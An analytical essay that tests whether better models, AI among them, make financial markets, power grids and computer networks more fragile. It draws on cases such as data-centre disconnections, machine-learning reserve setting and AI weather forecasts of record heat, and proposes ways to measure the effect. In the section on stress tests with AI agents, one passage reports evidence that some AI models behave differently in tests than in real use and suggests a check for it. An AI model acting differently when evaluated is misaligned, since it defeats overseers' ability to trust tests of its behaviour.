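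The case fits Minsky's account of prosperity and debt better than the claim that better models can make a system more fragile, because there is no evidence of an improved model. Trading halts designed for faulty AI would not have removed the fund's debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading, so more details may emerge, but such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing.

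Citadel later sold the positions at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an article in Risk.net. That would be expected if forced selling had pushed prices too low, as in August 2007. But the profit may also have come from buying at a discount or from a wider recovery in AI shares.

The losses also reached Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund. It lost about $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in roughly a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Part of the loss came from its stake in the fund and part from bets on Asian shares. Jane Street also handles thousands of trades within milliseconds, and a partner wrote in an internal note that its short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". Yet the firm reduced its risk in other strategies as well as in the ones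 that had lost money. A loss on a concentrated bet can therefore reduce the capital available for other trading, even when the automated part of the business is doing well.

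## Power grids, weather forecasts and computer networks

When a fund has to sell shares quickly, a low enough price usually attracts a buyer. But a power grid that loses a large plant has only seconds to replace the lost power, which is far too little time for a higher price to attract a new supplier.

Generators on a grid turn in step with one another, which keeps the alternating current at 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If customers use less, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Equipment shuts itself down to avoid damage when the frequency strays too far, and if enough of it shuts down, the whole grid can fail.

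Grid operators guard against this by paying for reserve, a buffer of power plants, batteries and large customers that stand ready to change their output or consumption at short notice. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), forecast errors alone can move the grid's frequency, and operators must then bring it back to 50 hertz without delay. From 2013, German operators also had to invite monthly offers for 3,000 megawatts of cuts in industrial consumption, half of it available within seconds. That is roughly the output of three large power stations.

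### Prices that make demand swing

Prices can help balance a grid over minutes or hours, because customers who pay the current wholesale price have a reason to use less when power is scarce. But Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter show in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011) that this also creates a feedback loop. The operator sets a price without knowing exactly how customers will respond, their response changes demand, and the new demand changes the next price.

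Suppose producers need a 2% higher price to supply 1% more power, and the operator sets each price to match the demand it has just seen. A disturbance then pushes the price 10% above normal. What happens next depends on how much customers change their demand when the price changes by 1%:

| Compared with normal | Customers respond by 0.25% | Customers respond by 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| First price | +10% | +10% |
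| Demand | −2.5% | −6% |
| Second price | −5% | −12% |
| Demand | +1.25% | +7.2% |
| Third price | +2.5% | +14.4% |

Swings in electricity prices die out when customers respond weakly to price changes and grow when customers respond strongly. Roozbehani and colleagues find that prices can become unstable once customers are more sensitive to price than producers are.

Home batteries and automatic controls make customers more sensitive to price. A device that reacts faster can therefore save its owner money while making the market less stable. This doesn't require AI, and nobody in the model cuts a safety buffer. Roozbehani and colleagues assume that the operator always has enough reserve, so their result concerns volatile prices rather than blackouts. The price swings would also appear on ordinary days, which doesn't fit the general claim. A controller between the wholesale market and its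 customers could reduce the swings, though it might also reduce efficiency.

### Solar panels with the same setting

In 2005 and 2006, Germany introduced rules that required small power plants, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. A high frequency means that the grid has too much power, so this was sensible at the time, when solar power was negligible. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar power, about 70% of it on the low-voltage network that the rules covered, according to Döring, who worked for the consulting firm Ecofys.

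BMWi cites a study in which about 9 GW of solar panels would have shut down together on a sunny day, while Döring puts the worst case at about 14 GW. Europe's shared grid could cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. If a surplus of 3 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz, losing 9 GW of solar power would have turned it into a shortage of 6 GW, twice what the reserve could cover. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, but there was far less solar power then.

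Another setting put the grid at risk when its frequency was too low rather than too high. Wind farms and other small plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would have shut down if it fell to 49.5 hertz, removing supply when the grid was already short of it.

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the German network technology forum FNN, estimated that about 315,000 solar installations needed new settings, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. One option was to have each type of equipment shut down at a different frequency. Kohli's simulation of AI advisers later found a similar benefit from giving each client different risk settings. FNN preferred to have panels reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Clean Energy Wire reports that this gradual reduction has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has helped steady the frequency in some cases.

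The shutdowns were automatic, but they followed a fixed threshold and involved no AI. The rule had stayed in force while solar power grew, and trust in the rule had not led operators to cut their reserve. The case shows that a monoculture can be dangerous even without overconfidence, although engineers recognised the danger before it caused a blackout.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Data centres have batteries and backup generators because even a brief drop in voltage can disrupt their computers. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes in its *Incident Review* what happened when many data centres switched to this backup power at the same time.

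At about 7pm on 10 July 2024, a part that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in the eastern United States. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and the fault caused six drops in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres had controls that moved the whole site to backup power after three such drops within a minute, and the site stayed there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW.

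Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of power stations, but not for the loss of so much demand. Losing demand leaves the grid with too much power, so frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level that evening.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026 on the grid that PJM operates in Virginia and other parts of the eastern United States. A transmission line failed at 7:56am, and protective equipment correctly removed it from service. Data centres using 2,970 MW then switched to their own generators. This raised the voltage, which led data centres using another 1,099 MW to do the same. Total demand in PJM's region dropped by about 3,800 MW, or almost 4%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

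This is a clear case of endogenous risk, because the second group of data centres was reacting to a disturbance created by the first. A buffer can also protect its owner while harming everyone else. Here, batteries and generators kept the computers running, but using them all at once passed the shock on to the grid.

The planners' problem was poor models, not too much trust in them. NERC (2026) reports that planning studies had failed to predict numerous losses of this kind since 2022, in Texas as well as the east. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. It listed seven actions, including more realistic simulations and better fault recorders, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The damage came from outdated assumptions about how customers behave, so step one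 of the general claim fails.

AI is involved mainly because it adds to demand for electricity, as one of the reasons data centres are multiplying. Simple voltage rules, not AI models, disconnected the data centres. According to PJM (2026), its region has about 10 GW of large computing sites and could add up to 30 GW by 2030. If the same proportion of that 40 GW disconnected, the grid would lose about 15 GW of demand. This estimate is pessimistic, because a single fault is unlikely to disturb data centres spread over several states.

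In November 2026, PJM asked the federal energy regulator to let it require these sites to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. NERC submitted its own proposals that month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Its draft standards cover computing sites of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), but PJM expects NERC to put off setting minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027.

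### Better forecasts and smaller reserves

Britain's grid is a closer match to the baker who cut her stock of flour. Its operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), now predicts solar power output with Quartz Solar, a machine-learning tool that uses satellite images and weather data. The tool's developer, the non-profit company Open Climate Fix, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that Quartz Solar is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools and has halved large errors.

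The forecasts help NESO decide how much reserve to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). The saving, which the developer estimates at £30 million a year, comes from holding less reserve. Here a better model has directly reduced the buffer, which is the tool's purpose.

A separate project uses machine learning to set the reserve itself. In an early trial, NESO found that it could hold about 300 MW less reserve in each trading period than under its existing method. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes plans to run the new tool beside the old one for up to a year, and then to cut reserve further with better solar forecasts. Control-room staff insisted that the model explain its recommendations, which should make errors easier to notice. But a year of testing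 mostly covers ordinary days, and an event that happens once in 20 years has only a 5% chance of occurring during the test.

NESO wants just enough reserve to meet its chosen level of risk. This follows the same logic as a bank's VaR limit. The new method can also increase the reserve when conditions look dangerous.

To see why that matters, suppose half of all days are calm, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 200 MW, and half are windy, with a standard deviation of 600 MW. An operator can hold the same reserve every day or adjust it to the weather:

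| | Same reserve every day | Reserve set daily |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve on a calm day | 1,200 MW | 500 MW |
| Reserve on a windy day | 1,200 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Average reserve | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Days when a forecast error causes a shortage | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Result if a 1,000 MW plant fails on a calm day | 200 MW to spare | 500 MW short |

If errors follow a bell curve, setting the reserve daily is cheaper and almost halves the number of shortages. But it leaves the grid exposed on calm days to plant failures, which are unrelated to the weather forecast. Carlson and Doyle's forest was similarly vulnerable to shocks its designer had not planned for.

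Operators can avoid this by covering large failures separately. Europe's ability to withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW does not depend on how good the solar forecasts are, so it works much like a flat cap on a bank's leverage. Daily methods can also take equipment failures into account. According to Staatscourant (2026), the Dutch official gazette, the national grid operator began moving to daily reserve-setting in September 2025 partly because its old method could not account for failures of particular plants or errors in wind and solar forecasts. The aim is still to contract no more reserve than necessary. Such methods need not use AI, although De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested one with machine learning in Belgium in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*.

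Better forecasts may only slow the growth of reserves. The Belgian grid operator, Elia, expects the flexibility it needs to balance supply and demand to rise by more than 50% over the next decade. Wind and solar power make supply harder to predict, so an operator can forecast better than before and still need larger reserves.

In the British case, forecasts improved and the operator used them to hold less reserve, which meets two of the three tests for the general claim. The third test is greater damage in a large shock, and for that we have no comparable evidence. The published savings cover only normal operation, and a well-chosen minimum reserve could prevent all of the extra damage.

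### Average skill and record-breaking heat

How much reserve a grid operator can safely give up depends on the forecast's worst errors, which an average score can hide. Suppose one forecast of electricity demand has errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW. A newer forecast is off by 200 MW on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day it is 3,000 MW too low. The newer forecast's root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, is 360 MW, so it looks 28% better than the older one.

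An operator who accepts a shortage on one day in 1,000 would need about 1,550 MW of reserve with the old forecast and 3,000 MW with the new one. If the operator assumes that the new errors also follow a bell curve, it will hold only about 1,110 MW and run short on one day in 100, ten times as often as it intended.

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now often beat physical models on average. But a 2026 global study by Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models predicted too few record-breaking extremes and underestimated their intensity, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this weakness came from the type of forecast being compared.

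Many AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimize the average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an 80% chance of being 35°C and a 20% chance of being 41°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 36.2°C. If the local record is 40°C, this forecast shows no sign of a record, even though the model may have accounted for the one-in-five chance of one. A single run of a physical model describes one possible day, so it might show 41°C.

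The fairer comparison is between ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the 50-member physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using temperatures over land throughout 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any at the same place, in the same month and at the same hour, from 1979 to 2017. They also tested the physical forecasts with a standard statistical correction.

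| | Physical | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gain over the physical ensemble | | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Gain in predicting whether a record would fall | | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The gains are for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last row, which covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. Records happened about 48% more often than the physical ensemble predicted. The AI ensembles were close to the correct rate, while the corrected physical forecasts predicted too many records. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every physical forecast made 12 and 36 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles gave a reasonable chance of such heat.

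These newer models therefore moved ahead for heat, but the size of their lead depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European Centre's own high-resolution forecasts, which contained about 796,000 local records in 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted records better in some tests, including forecasts made three days ahead.

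Wessel and colleagues then compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext2 again beat the physical ensemble at predicting records, by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. But half of the records at these stations were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical one. Some of these misses are expected, because a forecast for a wide area can't capture every local hot spot. Still, anyone who treated the hottest AI forecast as the worst case would have underestimated about half of the records.

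The study covers one year and one kind of weather. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can predict unprecedented tropical cyclones or rainfall, for which there are far fewer examples. The European Centre has also improved its physical ensemble since 2022. AI forecasts of extremes evidently don't have to be poor, so better average accuracy needn't hide a growing danger. Before cutting its reserve, an operator still has to check separately how well a model forecasts extremes of the weather that affects its own grid.

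### Shared computer services

Computer networks can fail together because many firms depend on the same supplier. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, had an outage of about fourteen and a half hours in October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage from 11:48pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20pm the next day. Errors in DynamoDB, a database service, lasted less than three hours, but a separate service that spreads traffic between computers had problems until the afternoon.

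InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage was caused by a hidden defect in the automatic system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. Other programs could no longer find the database, and several AWS services that relied on it failed, including the one that starts new virtual computers.

A backup is less useful than it appears if it depends on the same thing as the system it backs up. Suppose a company uses two services, each down 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together only 0.0001% of the time. If both fail whenever a database they share fails, they can be down together 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often. For the same reason, averaging across investors doesn't remove the errors they share.

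The defect was in ordinary software that AWS used to manage addresses automatically, not in an AI model. Some customers may have kept no copy of their systems in another region because years of reliable service persuaded them they didn't need one, but the cost of a copy is an equally good explanation.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 spread differently, through an automatic update. The security company sent a faulty file of detection settings to computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers were affected, yet they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few computers before it reached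 the rest. The file was not an AI model either, and the incident doesn't show that customers had cut their buffers because a model had improved.

### Repairs in a hurry

A run of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems within the week.

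The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or caused by criminals, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft said that AI was not to blame and traced its outage partly to a defect in a network repair. It had begun installing the repair over the summer, and the defect stayed hidden through months of normal service.

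AI had an indirect role in at least one case. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to repair them before attackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after these repairs, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

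Time spent testing a repair is a buffer, and finding flaws faster leaves less of it. Here, though, people gave up the buffer because they feared an attack, not because a better model had made them feel safe. Hurrying can also be the right choice. Suppose a company that tests a repair for ten days has a 10% chance of an attack that costs $10 million and a 1% chance that the repair causes a $1 million outage. Its expected loss is $1.01 million. If it installs the repair on the first day, the chance of an attack falls to 1% and the chance of an outage rises to 5%, so its expected loss falls to $150,000.

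The balance of benefit and risk in installing a software patch is less favourable for a country than for a single company. When banks, airlines and government agencies all install the same patch in the same week, one mistake in it can stop many of them at once.

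## What evidence would show the failure in AI-managed systems

Britain's electricity operator has better forecasts and needs less reserve, but nobody has measured whether a large failure would now do more damage. There is even less evidence in most other cases. A proper test of the general claim has to start with predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Four predictions

If the claim is right, researchers should see four changes after an AI model improves:

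| Prediction | Data | Who holds them | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises or buffers fall | Borrowing, capital and reserves before and after the new model | Banks, funds, grid operators and their supervisors | Adopters change their buffers no more than similar firms that kept the old model |
| Actions become more alike than shared information explains | Each firm's orders, and the information its AI received | Exchanges, trading firms and AI providers | After allowing for shared information, orders match no more closely than before |
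| Ordinary losses shrink while tail losses grow | Daily results, and losses in identical simulated shocks | Firms and supervisors | Tail losses shrink too, or stay the same |
| The effect is stronger where reliance is greater | The share of decisions AI makes without human approval | Firms and AI providers | Heavy users change no more than light users |

A study that finds no change counts against the claim only if it was precise enough to detect the predicted change. Adrian and Shin's estimates imply, for example, that a new model lowering measured risk by 10% should raise an investment bank's leverage by about 4% to 5%. A confidence interval from −1% to 1% would be strong evidence against the first prediction, but one from −6% to 8% would be consistent with both no change and the predicted rise.

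A smaller buffer can also be harmless if it only reflects smaller forecast errors, so researchers have to measure buffers against shocks that the model doesn't forecast, such as the failure of a power station.

Researchers could measure similarity by adapting the method of Ross and colleagues, who removed each model's response to mispricing and compared what remained. But Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness in a model's decisions. If shared habits and random noise contribute equally to the variation in single decisions, averaging five answers raises the correlation between two models from 0.5 to 0.83. Real agents usually act on one answer, so a study of markets should compare single decisions.

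Tail losses are harder to measure, because a year of about 250 trading days contains only two or three days in the worst 1%. Simulated shocks can supply more cases. Surveys that count the firms using AI, or the uses they make of it, are too crude to measure reliance. The Bank of England planned another survey of financial firms for 2026, and it could use such a survey to ask what share of orders AI places without a person's approval.

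### Why counting crises takes too long

The most obvious test is to wait and see whether countries that rely heavily on AI have more financial crises. Suppose crises strike in 4% of years where AI use is light, and heavy use doubles this to 8%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of country-years they need in each group is

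*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92)/(0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 the chance of detection. With 30 countries in each group, the study would take about 18 years, with roughly 22 crises expected in one group and 44 in the other. A five-year study would miss the doubling more than two-thirds of the time.

Smaller effects take far more data to detect. If AI raised the annual crisis rate from 4% to 6%, each group would need about 1,860 country-years. Detection is also harder when crises are rarer. Rich countries typically have one every 37 years, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 830 country-years per group.

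Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every country-year as independent. Heavy users of AI would probably be rich countries whose banks lend to one another, so their crises would tend to happen at the same time. They would also differ from light users in many other ways. After 18 years, the models researchers set out to study would be long out of date.

### Outages as a natural experiment

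Researchers can learn sooner by studying the behaviour that is supposed to come before a crisis. One way to do this is through a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes some people's access to a model, as a researcher would in a laboratory. A study by He uses ChatGPT outages in this way.

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT failed at 12:41pm New York time and stayed down until after the stock market closed. A study of the outage divided the rest of the trading day into 40 five-minute intervals and, for each share, compared them with the same intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. It left out 15 March because ChatGPT had also failed that day. The comparison allows for lasting differences between companies and for trading usually being heavier near the opening and the close.

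She repeated this for 21 outages, which lasted 101 minutes on average. Individual investors normally made about 65 trades per share in each interval, and about four fewer during outages.

The main confound is anything else that changed trading at the same time as the outages. The results barely changed when shares with company news were excluded or, separately, when outages near major economic announcements were excluded. In another test, each outage was treated as if it had happened a day earlier. Trading was lower than in the comparison group, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only partly reassuring, because the difference was in the same direction as for the real outages.

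OpenAI's reports gave the cause of 11 outages, and none had an obvious connection with the stock market. But the causes included a power failure at a cloud company's data centre, which could also disrupt brokers' apps and reduce trading even among people who never used ChatGPT. Researchers could check for this by excluding every outage that affected other online services. Market turmoil could also send so many people to ChatGPT that it crashes, but this is a less serious worry here because outages would then coincide with unusually busy trading, and He found the opposite.

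Records from AI companies would allow a stronger version of this test. Researchers could compare firms that lost access to their AI model with firms using another provider at the same time, since market-wide news would reach both groups. They could also test the fourth prediction by checking whether the firms that relied most on the model changed their trading most.

However, ChatGPT outages provide little evidence about flash crashes. ChatGPT was down for about 1% of American trading time in 2023 and 2024, so any given flash crash had only about a 1% chance of coinciding with an outage.

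Government bans can last longer than outages. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service stayed unavailable there for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts based in Italy then published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which suggests that losing the tool made the market less liquid. A separate study found that liquidity improved during outages, so the two results conflict on how chatbots affect liquidity on ordinary days.

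The ban may also have left individual investors less diversified. According to He, a study by Even-Tov and colleagues found that the shares in their portfolios moved together more and the portfolios became more volatile. This suggests that the chatbot helped investors individually, but better-diversified portfolios can still resemble one another, as with Wagner's banks.

### Comparisons over months and years

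To see whether firms gradually cut their buffers, researchers need lasting changes in AI use. Firms adopt new models at different times, so researchers can compare how buffers change at early adopters and at firms that have not yet adopted. If leverage rises from 3.0 to 3.6 at hedge funds that adopt a model and from 3.0 to 3.2 at the others, the estimated effect of adoption is an increase of 0.4.

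*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) used this method to study returns. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3% to 5% a year more than those that didn't, after allowing for ordinary market risk. Researchers could compare funds' leverage, or their losses in a simulated shock, in the same way. The main weakness of this method is that funds choose when to adopt. The study attributes part of the gain to the funds' AI specialists, so adopters probably differed from other funds in more than their software. Ambitious funds might both hire specialists and borrow more, without one causing the other.

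Version changes avoid some of this problem. When an AI company retires an old model, its customers have to switch by a date they didn't choose, and customers of other AI companies can serve as the comparison group. But the company usually announces the date in advance, so some customers may change their positions before then.

Power grids allow an even closer comparison, because NESO plans to run its new reserve-setting tool beside the old one, which would produce two recommendations for the same period. Researchers could test both against the actual forecast errors, and then against the sudden loss of a large power station. If the new tool's recommendation left no larger shortage than the old one's in either case, that would count against the claim. The trial can't show how staff will behave after years of trusting the tool, so researchers would also need to track how much reserve NESO actually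 holds over several years after the change.

### How the Bank of England tested a whole market

A stress test normally checks whether a particular bank would survive a shock. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, begun in June 2023, the Bank of England (2024) instead asked roughly 50 firms how they would respond to the same shock and to one another's actions. The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds.

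The imaginary crisis lasted ten working days. Yields on British government bonds, known as gilts, rose by 1.15 percentage points. The extra yield that investors demand on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund outside the exercise failed. The exercise had two rounds:

1. Each firm started from its real positions on 31 October 2023, calculated its losses and reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank added up the answers and estimated what firms outside the exercise would do.
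2. The Bank made the fall in corporate bonds worse and loans harder to get, to reflect the first answers. It then asked the firms whether they would change their plans.

The shock forced insurers, funds and other non-bank firms to find about £94 billion for margin calls. They met most of this by handing over bonds and other assets as collateral. Some then sold assets to rebuild their buffers, and many firms cut risk even though they were far from any limit. A simulation in which firms sell only when they reach a VaR limit would have missed those sales.

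Purchases and sales of gilts roughly balanced, although a few more sales would have exceeded what the banks were willing to buy. Corporate bonds did worse because sellers arrived much faster than buyers. Many funds had also planned to borrow from banks against their gilts, but the banks did not intend to lend that much. Each fund's plan could look sound on its own, so separate stress tests would not have exposed the problem.

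Several kinds of firm had larger buffers than in earlier crises. The Bank warned that regulation did not require all of these buffers, and that they could shrink as memories of those crises faded. Such a decline would match the fall in buffers described in the first prediction, but would happen without any improvement in a model.

The results depend on what firms said they would do and on positions that soon go out of date. In the market for loans secured on gilts, hedge funds as a group lent more than they borrowed in October 2023, but they became large borrowers during 2024, before the Bank published its report.

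### Adding AI agents to the exercise

The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that its stress testing, including system-wide exercises, would cover a range of AI scenarios. But a scenario about AI need not test AI traders. The Bank launched its second system-wide exercise in December 2025, according to its *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. That exercise concerns loans and company stakes that don't trade on public markets. It includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, but officials had not decided as of October 2026.

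The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in a 2027 test of whether firms can withstand cyberattacks, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test concerns keeping services running, not whether trading agents would all sell at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered that danger separately in November.

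In such an exercise, the Bank has to ask human managers what they would do, but it could run copies of AI agents and watch what they do. It could also give the same shock to an older and a newer version of each agent, which is impossible in a real crisis.

The Bank would have to vary the agents and their starting positions separately. Suppose a simulated crash produced these total losses, in millions of pounds:

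| | Positions from before the upgrade | Positions from after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Old agents trade during the crash | 100 | 150 |
| New agents trade during the crash | 80 | 120 |

Starting from the same positions, the new agents lose 20% less than the old ones. But firms took larger positions after the upgrade, so the upgraded system loses 120 where the old one would have lost 100, as the general claim predicts for a large shock. A loss below 100 for the upgraded system would count against the claim. Firms might have changed their positions for other reasons, so the Bank would also need figures from firms that kept their old agents.

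Two rounds would be too few, since agents can react to one another many times a minute. The Bank would need a simulated market in which prices respond to each batch of orders. It would also need new scenarios, because a language model's training data probably covers 2008, and its orders might reflect what happened next. Breeden also notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. The Bank could check for this by replaying a recent ordinary day and comparing the agents' orders with those they actually placed. If the orders didn't match, the Bank would have little reason to trust the simulated crash, though a match wouldn't prove that the agents would behave the same way in a real one.

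The BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to study how agents amplify stress. It could help develop these methods, but its simulated managers would not have real firms' positions, instructions or limits.

### Early warnings

Supervisors want to detect growing fragility before a shock. They can't treat low volatility as a sign of safety, because prices can be calm either when firms have little debt or when heavily indebted firms are still buying.

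A good accuracy record is also weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening each day, the chance of none in *N* days is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. After 1,000 trading days (about four years) without a disaster, the true chance could still be 0.3% a day, or about one disaster every 16 months. By the same calculation, showing that disasters happen no more than once in 20 years would take about 60 years without one. A forecast can also match outcomes perfectly because it helped to cause them, as with the bank whose interest rates doubled its borrowers' defaults.

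Supervisors would get better warnings by measuring what firms might be forced to do. With confidential records of positions, they could estimate how much AI-managed funds would sell after a 5% fall in prices and compare that with how much other firms could buy. If the funds would sell £10 billion of bonds and banks would buy only £3 billion, the market is fragile even if it looks calm. In Kohli's simulations, an index based partly on the AI advisers' total trading predicted forced selling far better than the concentration of AI providers did.

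The same records can show crowding. One simple measure of the overlap between two portfolios is the sum, across all assets, of the smaller of their two percentage holdings. If one fund has 50% in bank shares and 30% in oil, and another has 40% in bank shares, 10% in oil and the rest elsewhere, they overlap by at least 50%. A rise in overlap after many funds adopt the same AI model would support the second prediction if it was larger than the rise among funds that had the same information but used other models.

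A warning may come too late to help. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use mathematical models to argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm from an AI model that many firms share. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their argument assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. That would be true of some payments, but not of an order that an exchange can still cancel. Their figures are illustrative, and they say the central open problem is fitting the theory to data from real AI systems and markets.

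Any of these measures could also stop working once firms have a reason to improve their scores, as German banks' risk estimates did. Suppose a supervisor bars any AI provider from serving more than 30% of the market. Firms could switch to several providers whose products all use the same underlying model. The measure would improve, but the firms would still make the same mistakes. Funds that report their holdings at the end of each month could reduce their overlap for a day and then buy the same shares back.

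Supervisors can make their measures harder to game by using daily records instead of month-end reports, and by measuring what agents do instead of which company supplied them. They can also compare firms' scores on each published measure with their losses in an unannounced simulated shock. If the scores keep improving but the losses don't fall, supervisors have reason to suspect that firms are gaming the measure, although it may have been a poor measure from the start.
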